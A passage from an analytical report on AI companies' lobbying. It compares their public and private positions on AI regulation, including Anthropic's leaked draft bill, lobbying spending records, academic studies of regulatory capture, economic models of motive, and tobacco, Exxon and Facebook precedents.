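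On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI also supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement of this kind. The company endorsed only parts of the bill, which left it free to ask for changes. Google, Microsoft and Meta are not known to have endorsed any of it.

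### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which hurt the company's reputation for supporting strict rules. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But the draft was weaker than the framework on several points.

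| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluators | Published standards, a possible licensing system, and ratings to stop companies picking the most lenient | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including direct action by an agency | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court |
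| State laws | Override them only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework | Override laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stop states from suspending a model |
| Updating the rules | Annual review of who is covered, with a possible role for agency rulemaking | The Commerce Department may not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

The court procedure was among the options Anthropic had published in June, but the details made it much harder to use. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

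Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how much an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably be harder under the draft than under existing law.

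If an evaluator found that a new Anthropic model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, under the draft the evaluator would report this to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then prepare its own case and take it to court, where Anthropic could argue that an order would drive away customers. States could not order the model offline in the meantime. By contrast, the aviation regulator in Amodei's essay can ground an aircraft.

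Charlie Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, criticised the draft's rules on evaluators. He argued that if anyone can register as an evaluator, and the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks. Anthropic had warned about the same problem in June, calling it "evaluator shopping", and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but better on some subjects, such as the security of AI companies and the risks of automated AI research.

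Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in the form of a bill, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. He made a separate point about each of the main criticisms:

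1. On preemption, he promised new wording that would leave states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.
2. On blocking, he said the power needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be "so high that the power never gets used".
3. On the thresholds for harm, he said Anthropic had taken them from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again.

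Cimino compared the court procedure to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answered that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He wanted the same for AI, so that a model could be taken down before the case was argued, because some mistakes with advanced AI could not be undone. Cimino's worry about abuse was plausible, since the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models that June. Hashim thought this experience had shaped the draft, but the draft would also have limited what a careful government could do.

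In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's latest appeal for federal rules had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Bullock then wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation and that people should now judge them by their actions. Amodei answered on 7 December with a long post about his own part in lobbying. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that Anthropic had pushed for laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than California's, and that for every article he published, he spent as much time on similar work behind the scenes.

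Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes, presenting the federal draft as a complete bill and making its preemption clause too broad. He said he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

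His account is hard to reconcile with the October statement that Congress should act on the draft's policies. Either Anthropic was asking legislators to adopt those policies and its chief executive had not read its most specific federal request, or it was only illustrating its ideas and the spokesperson had overstated the draft's importance. The offices that received the draft privately had little reason to assume it was only an illustration. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill remains the clearest case of a large AI company backing strict rules for itself while legislators were still considering them.

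## What do lobbying records and systematic studies show?

Lobbying records show that AI companies are spending more to influence governments, and studies of written submissions show that businesses want lighter AI rules than other groups do. Neither shows how often a company asks for one thing in public and another in private. US filings don't include what the lobbyist asked for. The four studies described here draw on consultation replies, public comments, expert opinion and news reports, but none compares a company's public and private positions on the same rule.

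### Lobbyists and spending in Washington

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying the US federal government on AI at least once. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, compared with 11% in 2022. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, bases these figures on a search of House disclosure records for AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. About 90% of the 2025 lobbyists mentioned AI itself.

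The total includes many lobbyists who had little to do with the duties of model makers. A lobbyist who raised AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists, more than Google, and the American Hospital Association had 28. The search also missed some relevant work. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company that wrote "energy infrastructure" on its form may have been lobbying about data centres.

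The table combines their counts with spending in the second quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with comparable figures for all five companies. The spending figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

| Firm | Federal lobbying spending, April to June 2026 | Lobbyists who reported AI work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | 55 |
| Google | $3.57 million | 45 |
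| Microsoft | $2.69 million | 63 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | 28 or fewer |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | 28 or fewer |

Microsoft had more AI lobbyists than Meta but spent less than half as much. The spending totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for the largest firms includes digital taxes, privacy, content moderation and trade, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's lead in spending therefore doesn't show that it cares most about AI law. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to interpret because AI is their whole business, but both companies also lobby on issues such as copyright and defence contracts.

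Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the reporting arm of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures for the same three companies total $4.42 million.

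Published totals for a company's lobbying spending often differ. For 2025, Raw Story puts spending by Google's parent company, Alphabet, at $16.62 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts it at $13.10 million. Analysts may be counting payments to outside lobbying firms differently. A company can include these payments in its own total, and the firms report the same money as income, so anyone who adds the two figures counts that money twice.

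The trend within a single set of figures is more reliable. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years.

### What a US filing leaves out

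Anthropic's lobbying filing for the second quarter listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The filing does not show whether the company sought strict safety standards or none.

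The amount a company spends on lobbying is a poor guide to its position on regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters of 2026, yet that summer it supported the stricter Massachusetts bill that OpenAI criticised. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO noted in the same article that some companies favour more oversight.

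Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data show that lobbying grew while Congress failed to pass a major AI law. This fits their claim, but it also fits the possibility that proposed bills led companies to hire more lobbyists. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and companies have a reason to hire lobbyists for each one, whether to stop it, improve it or help it pass.

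A filing also gives one total for each client and does not break it down by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but a contract that covers AI may also cover taxes and trade.

Shared lobbyists make the records even harder to interpret. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked for lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Two clients could therefore report the same lobbyist and the same bill while wanting different outcomes.

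Federal lobbying records omit some attempts to influence policy. The Lobbying Disclosure Act generally does not count people as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally calls a senator need not register. Lobbying in state capitals falls under state rules, so the federal records also omit the negotiations over the Massachusetts bill and California's SB 1047, where companies were arguing about specific duties. Election spending is recorded separately.

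### Meetings and declared spending in Brussels

Companies also dominate the EU's meeting records. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held from the start of 2023 to that autumn. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them (about 87%), civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. The AI Act was in its final negotiations at the time.

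Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry declares lobbying spending of €151 million a year in the EU Transparency Register, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared about €10 million, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million.

An imbalance in meetings is evidence of unequal access, but it arises partly because the Act affects thousands of companies, while far fewer campaign groups employ someone to work on it. The count also gives the same weight to a courtesy call and a discussion of draft articles, and in 2023 it left out meetings with lower-ranking officials, who did much of the drafting. The spending figures are the companies' own estimates. They cover all EU policy, including competition and data protection law, so they cannot show how much Google or Microsoft spent on the AI Act.

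### What businesses write when anyone can read it

Researchers can study many public positions because governments publish the replies to their consultations. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, held a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The respondents were businesses, non-governmental organisations, research institutes and other groups based in the EU. The study used regression analysis to test whether their concerns about AI and the rules they wanted differed by type of group and country.

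They had three main findings:

- Every type of group expressed concern about AI and supported EU regulation with some mandatory requirements.
- Businesses worried less about the harms of AI than other groups did, and preferred laxer rules.
- The difference between businesses and other groups was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

These results make the pattern of 2023 look less surprising. A business could openly support mandatory rules and ask for them to be lenient in the same published reply. Tallberg and colleagues call business interests "particularly obscure" because companies had called for more regulation of AI and had also lobbied the EU to reduce the burden. Their sources for this are news reports of Altman's testimony and of OpenAI's lobbying.

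The study cannot show whether any individual company was consistent, because it measures averages across groups and because a company's reply to a public consultation may differ from what its lobbyists say in a meeting. The consultation also came before the dispute over general-purpose systems, so it provides little evidence about the rule on which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied hardest.

US federal agencies publish the comments they receive on planned rules and requests for information, and Google's 2023 filing to the NTIA was one such comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 such requests from 10 agencies to test a theory called information capture. According to this theory, companies gain influence by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can check or match.

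The researchers first removed short comments, most of them from individuals, and copies sent in mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research, legal texts, government documents and websites. Their statistical model adjusted for comment length because longer comments cite more sources.

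The results did not fit the theory. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. A university comment of the same length contained about 2.4 times as many, and a comment from a civil society group 2.3 times as many. Businesses cited research articles 83% less often than they cited websites. They were also not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that produced more than half of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

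Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies make informal arguments and leave the legal detail to their associations. If so, a researcher who reads only the comments submitted under Google's or Microsoft's name will miss some of the arguments those companies pay trade associations to make.

The data do not fully support the title's contrast between "honest brokers", who widen the options before a regulator, and advocates, who narrow them. Civil society groups cited more kinds of evidence, but a group can cite fifty sources for one side of a question. The researchers did not record which policy each comment supported or how it used a citation, and they acknowledge that they could not measure the effect on regulators. Their study does weaken the idea that AI companies overwhelm agencies with research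 through public comments. It does not show whether they do so in meetings, where Google, for instance, could present internal test results that nobody else sees.

### Interviews and news reports about capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in US policy on general-purpose AI. They asked which policies would count as capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts mainly feared that there would be no regulation, or that it would be weak or overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

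Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned industry influence over academic research. Companies set agendas partly through speeches and testimony, so their public statements matter as well as their private lobbying. Altman's discussion of licences for future models, for example, took up time that senators could have spent on GPT-4.

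These numbers count the experts who mentioned each tactic. An expert may mention agenda-setting because it is common, because it is easy to suspect, or because Altman's hearing had been in the news. The 17 experts also follow the same debates and read the same investigations, so their answers are not 17 independent pieces of evidence. The interviews are more useful for identifying tactics to look for than for measuring how often companies use them.

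In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues defined 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing laws and sponsoring events. Two of the researchers independently read each of 100 news articles, labelled the mechanisms it described, and then resolved their disagreements through discussion.

The study recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. Attempts to influence public debate were the most common category, followed by evading or reinterpreting the law. Among the accompanying arguments, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

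One of the 27 mechanisms, "ethics washing", comes close to the accusation against OpenAI. It means posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. To apply this label, a coder has to decide whether the company's actions were meaningful, which is the point in dispute. The label for lobbying is too broad, because it covers any communication meant to influence decisions. Read literally, it would include even Anthropic's lobbying for stricter rules in Massachusetts.

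The coders also found the labels hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead one coder to adopt the other's interpretation. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how often capture occurs, so the 249 instances are not an estimate of its frequency.

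### Which private documents become public

The same study shows how much the choice of material matters. The researchers drew 25 of its 100 articles at random from a collection that experts had compiled while following the subject, and took the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters articles. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively.

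Neither 40% nor 3% is the true frequency of lobbying, because people worried about capture notice and save stories about it, while a news agency reports mostly on announcements and court cases and seldom learns of private meetings. But a reader who saw only one collection would form a very different impression from a reader who saw only the other.

Like the experts' collection, the available documents about private lobbying are a selective sample. Journalists usually request records after they suspect a story, and Corporate Europe Observatory chooses its targets as part of a campaign against corporate influence. Neither has much reason to publish a letter that repeats what a company has already written on its blog. Whoever leaked Anthropic's draft bill also chose it from everything the company had sent to Congress.

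An invented example shows how much selective publicity could exaggerate the share of lobbying papers that conflict with companies' public positions. Suppose companies wrote 100 unpublished papers on the AI Act, and 10 of them contained such a conflict. Journalists and campaigners obtain and publicise eight of those 10, because a conflict makes news, but only nine of the other 90. Eight of the 17 papers the public sees, or 47%, then contain a conflict, compared with 10% of all the papers.

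The published documents could also make companies look more consistent than they are. Companies may save their most sensitive requests for unrecorded conversations, and officials can black out passages before release.

Rules on access to records also distort the comparison between Washington and Brussels. Almost everything known about what OpenAI and Microsoft told the Senate in 2023 comes from public testimony, because Congress is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Much of what is known about their requests in Brussels comes from documents the Commission and governments had to release. The familiar contrast between support for regulation in Washington and resistance to it in Brussels is therefore partly a contrast between public and private statements. The available records don't show whether OpenAI privately told Senate staff what it told the Commission or pressed them to adopt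 licensing.

Selection does not make any single document, such as OpenAI's white paper, less reliable. But the documents cannot show how AI companies usually behave, or be used to rank companies by how much their private lobbying contradicts their public statements. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may look worse than Amazon or IBM simply because more people have requested their letters.

### Comparing each company with itself

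A better study would compare a company's public and private statements on the same provision at about the same time. Birhane and colleagues mention research by Gorwa and others that did use freedom-of-information requests, but the findings they cite from it are methods of lobbying, such as gaining access to officials and building coalitions. A direct comparison could work as follows:

1. The researchers choose the provisions before they see any documents. For the AI Act, these might include the high-risk duties for makers of general-purpose systems, outside testing and the disclosure of generated text.
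2. They select companies by a fixed rule, such as every developer above a certain revenue, and include some campaign groups and trade unions for comparison.
3. They collect all public statements from a set period and send identical document requests about every organisation to the same institutions. They also report the requests that turn up nothing of interest.
4. Two coders score each statement without knowing who wrote it or whether it was public. The scale runs from −2 for removing a rule, through −1 for weakening it, 0 for taking no side and +1 for supporting it, to +2 for making it stricter.
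5. For each company and provision, the researchers subtract the private score from the public one.

A positive gap means the company sounded more favourable to the rule in public than in private. In September 2023, for example, Microsoft's Brad Smith agreed in the Senate that the most capable models may need testing by outside experts, which might score +1. Microsoft's request in Europe to remove references to independent experts would score −2, so the gap would be 3. Google opposed special rules for models in both Washington and Brussels, so its gap on that subject would be close to zero.

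OpenAI's case would often produce no score. Its white paper asked for a conditional exemption from the high-risk duties, but Altman did not discuss those duties in the Senate, so there is no public statement to compare with the request. The coders should record this as silence, not as a zero. A company that regularly makes private requests on subjects it never mentions in public has not contradicted itself, but outsiders would want to know about those requests. Google's and Microsoft's request to make the assessment of discrimination optional might be one of them.

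The campaign groups and unions provide a baseline, because any organisation may be more willing to compromise in private than in public. A union, for example, might publicly demand a ban while telling officials that it would accept an audit. If the gap between companies' public and private positions were no larger than the unions', it would look like ordinary negotiation.

Coding the papers would take a lot of work, but it should be easier than coding news articles, because whether a paper contains a request for lawmakers to delete a duty is a narrower question than whether an article describes ethics washing. Tallberg and colleagues have already shown that researchers can compare hundreds of public submissions, and Tran and colleagues' method suggests that language models could help find the relevant passages.

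Obtaining the private statements would be harder. In the EU, researchers would have to send requests to the Commission, the Council and national governments, since Microsoft's and Google's papers on foundation models came from Sweden. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and Tran and colleagues used it to request 146 comments that agencies had not posted. Researchers could also use it to request the Commerce Department's correspondence with AI companies. The Act doesn't cover Congress, so they would have to rely on companies or legislators' offices to share their papers voluntarily, and those with more to hide would be less likely to agree.

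## Which motives could explain the gap, and how can they be told apart?

Measuring the gap between a company's public and private positions, however precisely, would not show why it exists. There are five main explanations. The company may want to burden its competitors, or it may tailor its message to each audience. It may sincerely want rules, as long as they bind its rivals too. Its departments may be responding to different demands without a common plan, or its position may have changed as the evidence or politics changed. Several of these explanations can apply to the same company, and each is useful only if the company could act in a way that would count against it.

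### Raising rivals' costs

A large company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rivals stop competing. Predatory pricing loses money now for later profits that may never come, while raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because companies with higher costs sell less. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors "while being virtually costless to the predator".

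In their model, one dominant company competes with a fringe of small ones. A measure that raises everyone's costs is sure to benefit the dominant company if, at its existing output:

increase in the price it can charge > increase in its own average cost

Suppose a rule adds $3 to the small companies' cost of producing one more unit and $1 to the dominant company's average cost. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by $3 and the dominant company earns $2 more per unit. If customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the dominant company earns $1 less per unit.

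Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which grow with output. But much of the cost of a licence for AI models would be fixed, so it would not change the cost of serving another customer. The licence would help the large company only if it drove some competitors out or kept new ones from entering. The figures below are invented.

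| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $25 million |
| Annual profit without a licence | $2 billion | $3 million |
| Annual cost of the licence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 80% |
| Result with a licence | Profit of $1.98 billion | Loss of $17 million |

Suppose ten such small developers close, and their customers had been spending $250 million a year. If the large developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs to win $50 million of that business to recover the $20 million cost of its licence. If it wins $75 million, it comes out $10 million ahead. If most of the customers go to another large developer instead, the spending on the licence will have helped a competitor.

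The same company would have good reason to resist a rule whose cost grows with the number of customers. If checking each high-risk use of a model costs $50,000 a year, a large developer with 10,000 such uses pays $500 million, a quarter of its profit, while a small one with ten uses pays $500,000, a sixth of its profit. The French draft of the EU AI Act came close to such a rule, and it exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. A company that wanted to burden smaller rivals could therefore support licensing in Washington and oppose the French draft in Brussels.

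This flexibility makes the explanation hard to refute, but a company with this motive should still oppose exemptions for small competitors, because they would remove the company's advantage.

The motive is also less plausible for the most advanced models, where entry is already very expensive. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that such models cost a great deal to train and little to run, which pushes the market towards a natural monopoly. A $20 million licence would add little to that barrier. They expected intense competition among less advanced models, so a licence for those would harm competitors more, but Altman and Smith did not ask for one. Vipra and Korinek still warned regulators about "strategic lobbying" by leading developers.

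### Cheap talk to two audiences

A company that calls for regulation has several audiences, and they don't all hear the same things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't. The speaker's claims are cheap talk that the listeners can't verify, and each listener then acts on what she believes.

Their model can be applied to a company that either can accept strict rules or privately wants lighter ones. Its two audiences are the public, which decides whether to trust the company, and officials, who decide how strict to make the law. Each invented number below is what the company gains if an audience believes the truth about its position rather than the opposite.

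| What is true of the company | Gain from the public | Gain from officials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can live with strict rules | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| It wants lighter rules | −2 | +3 | +1 |

In a private meeting with officials, both gains are positive, so the company tells the truth and the officials can believe it. When speaking only to the public, a company that wants lighter rules is better off hiding that preference, so the public learns nothing from its support for regulation. When the company makes a single statement to both audiences, both totals are positive and it is honest with everyone. Farrell and Gibbons call this "one-sided discipline", since the presence of the officials makes the company honest with the public.

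Publicity does not always help officials learn what a company wants. If public trust were worth more, so that −2 became −5, the second total would be −2. A company that wanted lighter rules would then claim to accept strict ones in the joint statement, and officials would learn less than they would have in private. This is a reason to hold some meetings confidentially.

The model also complicates the usual accusation. Listeners who know that the company meets officials privately should ignore its public call for regulation, so the call can earn undeserved trust only from people who don't know what the company says in those meetings, such as the senators who questioned Altman in May 2023. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which may deter a company from saying things that a later leak could expose.

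If this explanation is right, a company should sound more favourable to a rule in public than in private at about the same time. If it makes the same request in both, the explanation fails.

### Sincere concern under competition

A company may believe its products are dangerous and still refuse to slow down alone. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition could push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A law can solve this problem by making every competitor wait.

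Suppose a company could test a new model for three more months. It values the reduction in risk at $100 million if all developers test, but at only $50 million if it tests alone, because its rivals' models would remain dangerous. Waiting alone would cost it $300 million in lost sales, while waiting along with everyone else would cost $50 million. It would lose $250 million by testing voluntarily, but gain $50 million from a law that binds all developers. A law that applied only to this company would also leave it $250 million worse off, so it could sincerely support the first law and oppose the second.

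A sincere company may also resist rules it considers useless. But any company can use this as an excuse to oppose a rule that becomes expensive, so the explanation is easier to test when a company has said in advance what it would accept. If it is sincere, it should support a binding text that covers it and its main rivals while lawmakers can still change the text, and it should not oppose a safeguard it has publicly called necessary.

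### Organised hypocrisy

The inconsistency may not come from any one person's decision. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation researcher, studied local governments that had to satisfy conflicting demands from voters, officials and businesses. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he argued that an organisation can respond to such demands separately, by saying one thing, deciding another and doing a third. He called this hypocrisy, but saw it as a way for the organisation to keep the support it needs to survive.

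One city had little money and many expensive projects. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 investments and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they moved it to second to last. The budget a month later left it out, and the next year the city built only a new town hall. Supporters of the other projects had received only a promise, a place on a list or a line in the budget.

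A company's public statements and private lobbying can conflict without anyone planning it. Brunsson writes that such inconsistencies arise easily where departments are partly independent, even if each person in them is consistent. In an AI company, researchers may worry about dangerous models, the chief executive may address public fear of them, and lobbyists in Brussels may be assigned to reduce the cost of a draft law. Each could believe what they say without having read what the others have sent.

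*The Organization of Hypocrisy* (Brunsson, 1989) extended the idea to conflicts between ideology and action that help an organisation survive. A company can benefit from such a conflict without having designed it, so the benefit alone is not evidence of a plan. The explanation would fail if the same person took both positions, or if an internal document showed that managers had coordinated them.

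### Changed views or a changed political climate

Some apparent gaps disappear when the statements are read in date order. A company may learn that its models are more dangerous than it thought, or that a rule it supported would not work. It may also keep its views but adjust its requests to what a new government is likely to accept.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, attributes the decline in companies' support for regulation to politics. It argues that companies presented themselves as "pro-regulation" in 2023 and dropped their support as power shifted towards people who opposed regulation.

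If a company changes its position because the evidence about risk or the politics has changed, its statements should differ over time, but at any one time it should tell everyone the same thing. The two causes can be told apart only when they would move the company in opposite directions. If models become more dangerous while the government becomes more hostile to regulation, a company that follows the evidence should ask for more rules, and one that follows the politics should ask for fewer.

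### Tobacco, oil and Facebook

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, is the best-documented older case. In February 2000 it endorsed regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while still fighting the agency's authority over tobacco in the Supreme Court. Congress gave the FDA that authority in June 2009, with the company's support. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports that competitors opposed the law and complained that it would strengthen Philip Morris, the market leader.

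They had grounds for the complaint. According to Investor's Business Daily, Philip Morris had about 51% of the US market when the law was under debate, and its nearest competitor, Reynolds American, had about 28%. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win over Marlboro smokers. The law also required FDA approval for most new products, but not for those on the market by 15 February 2007. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argued that even a law that was perfect for public health would have benefited Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market.

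Raising rivals' costs fits this case well but doesn't fully explain it. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), written before the law passed, noted that less advertising would probably shrink total cigarette sales as well, and concluded that the split within the industry "remains a mystery". Philip Morris also wanted to repair its reputation. Its own market research, quoted in UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), indicated that 63% of the public felt FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to settle the terms while Republicans controlled Congress.

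The company's private position was sometimes more favourable to regulation than its public one. Barker reports that the company publicly criticised two early bills while privately gathering support for them, because it did not want to appear to be dictating terms to Congress. Its private support had limits, and its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill a bill that exposed it to certain damages claims under state law. Researchers know this because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, and they have nothing on that scale for AI companies.

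ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax looks more like empty talk. Rex Tillerson, then its chief executive, endorsed a tax in January 2009, when the incoming Obama administration planned instead to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2013, after that plan failed in Congress, he said he would not support introducing a carbon tax "today".

In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist, discussed the tax with reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative arm, who were posing as recruiters. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* reports that McCoy said on the recording that nobody was going to propose such a tax, but "it gives us a talking point". *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* (Volcovici, 2021) quotes him calling the tax "a nonstarter". If he was right, Exxon could support the tax without having to pay it, and could point to that support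 while opposing measures that were more likely to pass.

Exxon disputed this. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised for the remarks and said they did not reflect the company's positions, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). A spokesman told Unearthed that the two lobbyists it had recorded had not helped develop those positions. A House Oversight Committee (2021) letter to Greenpeace also objected that the videos appeared "substantially edited". Tillerson's reversal is therefore better evidence than the recording, because he made both statements openly and had the authority to set policy. If Exxon's defence is accurate, the contrast between McCoy's remarks and his employer's positions fits more closely with Brunsson's description of partly independent departments.

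Facebook's motive is the hardest of the three to identify. In March 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the Washington Post for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt something like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Earlier that month, the Observer had reported from leaked documents that Facebook had lobbied politicians against data privacy laws, including the GDPR. By then the law had applied to Facebook for ten months, so extending it elsewhere would have been cheaper for Facebook than for competitors that did not yet comply. But Zuckerberg was also writing a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, when new rules looked likely regardless of what he said.

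In 2021 Zuckerberg proposed to Congress that platforms should keep their legal immunity for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. This rule could burden small rivals, because Facebook already employed thousands of moderators and a small website might employ none. However, Zuckerberg added that what counted as adequate could depend on a platform's size, which a company that cared only about burdening small rivals would have left out.

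### Which predictions held for the AI companies

The table applies one test for each explanation to four AI companies, using their requests on the EU AI Act and their later conduct on US bills as evidence.

| Explanation and what it predicts | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs: the company opposes exemptions for small competitors | Failed: wanted lighter rules for start-ups | Failed: wanted to cover only the most capable models | Failed: made no such demand | Failed: proposed rules only for large developers |
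| Cheap talk: it favours a rule more in public than in private | Unclear: its statements concerned different rules | Held on outside experts | Failed on special rules for models | Held in part: its draft bill was weaker than its published framework |
| Sincere concern: it backs a binding text that covers itself before the text is final | Mixed: backed federal audits, opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | Mixed: backed a Senate framework in 2023, no known bill since | No known case | Held on the Massachusetts bill |
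| Organised hypocrisy: different people take the conflicting positions without a joint plan | Weak: Altman took both positions in May 2023 | Possible: no internal records | Little conflict to explain | Held, if Amodei's account is accurate |
| Changed views or climate: its position changes over time but not between audiences | Held for the changes of 2025 and 2026 | Failed in September 2023 | Held in part: accepted an oversight body in 2026 | Unclear |

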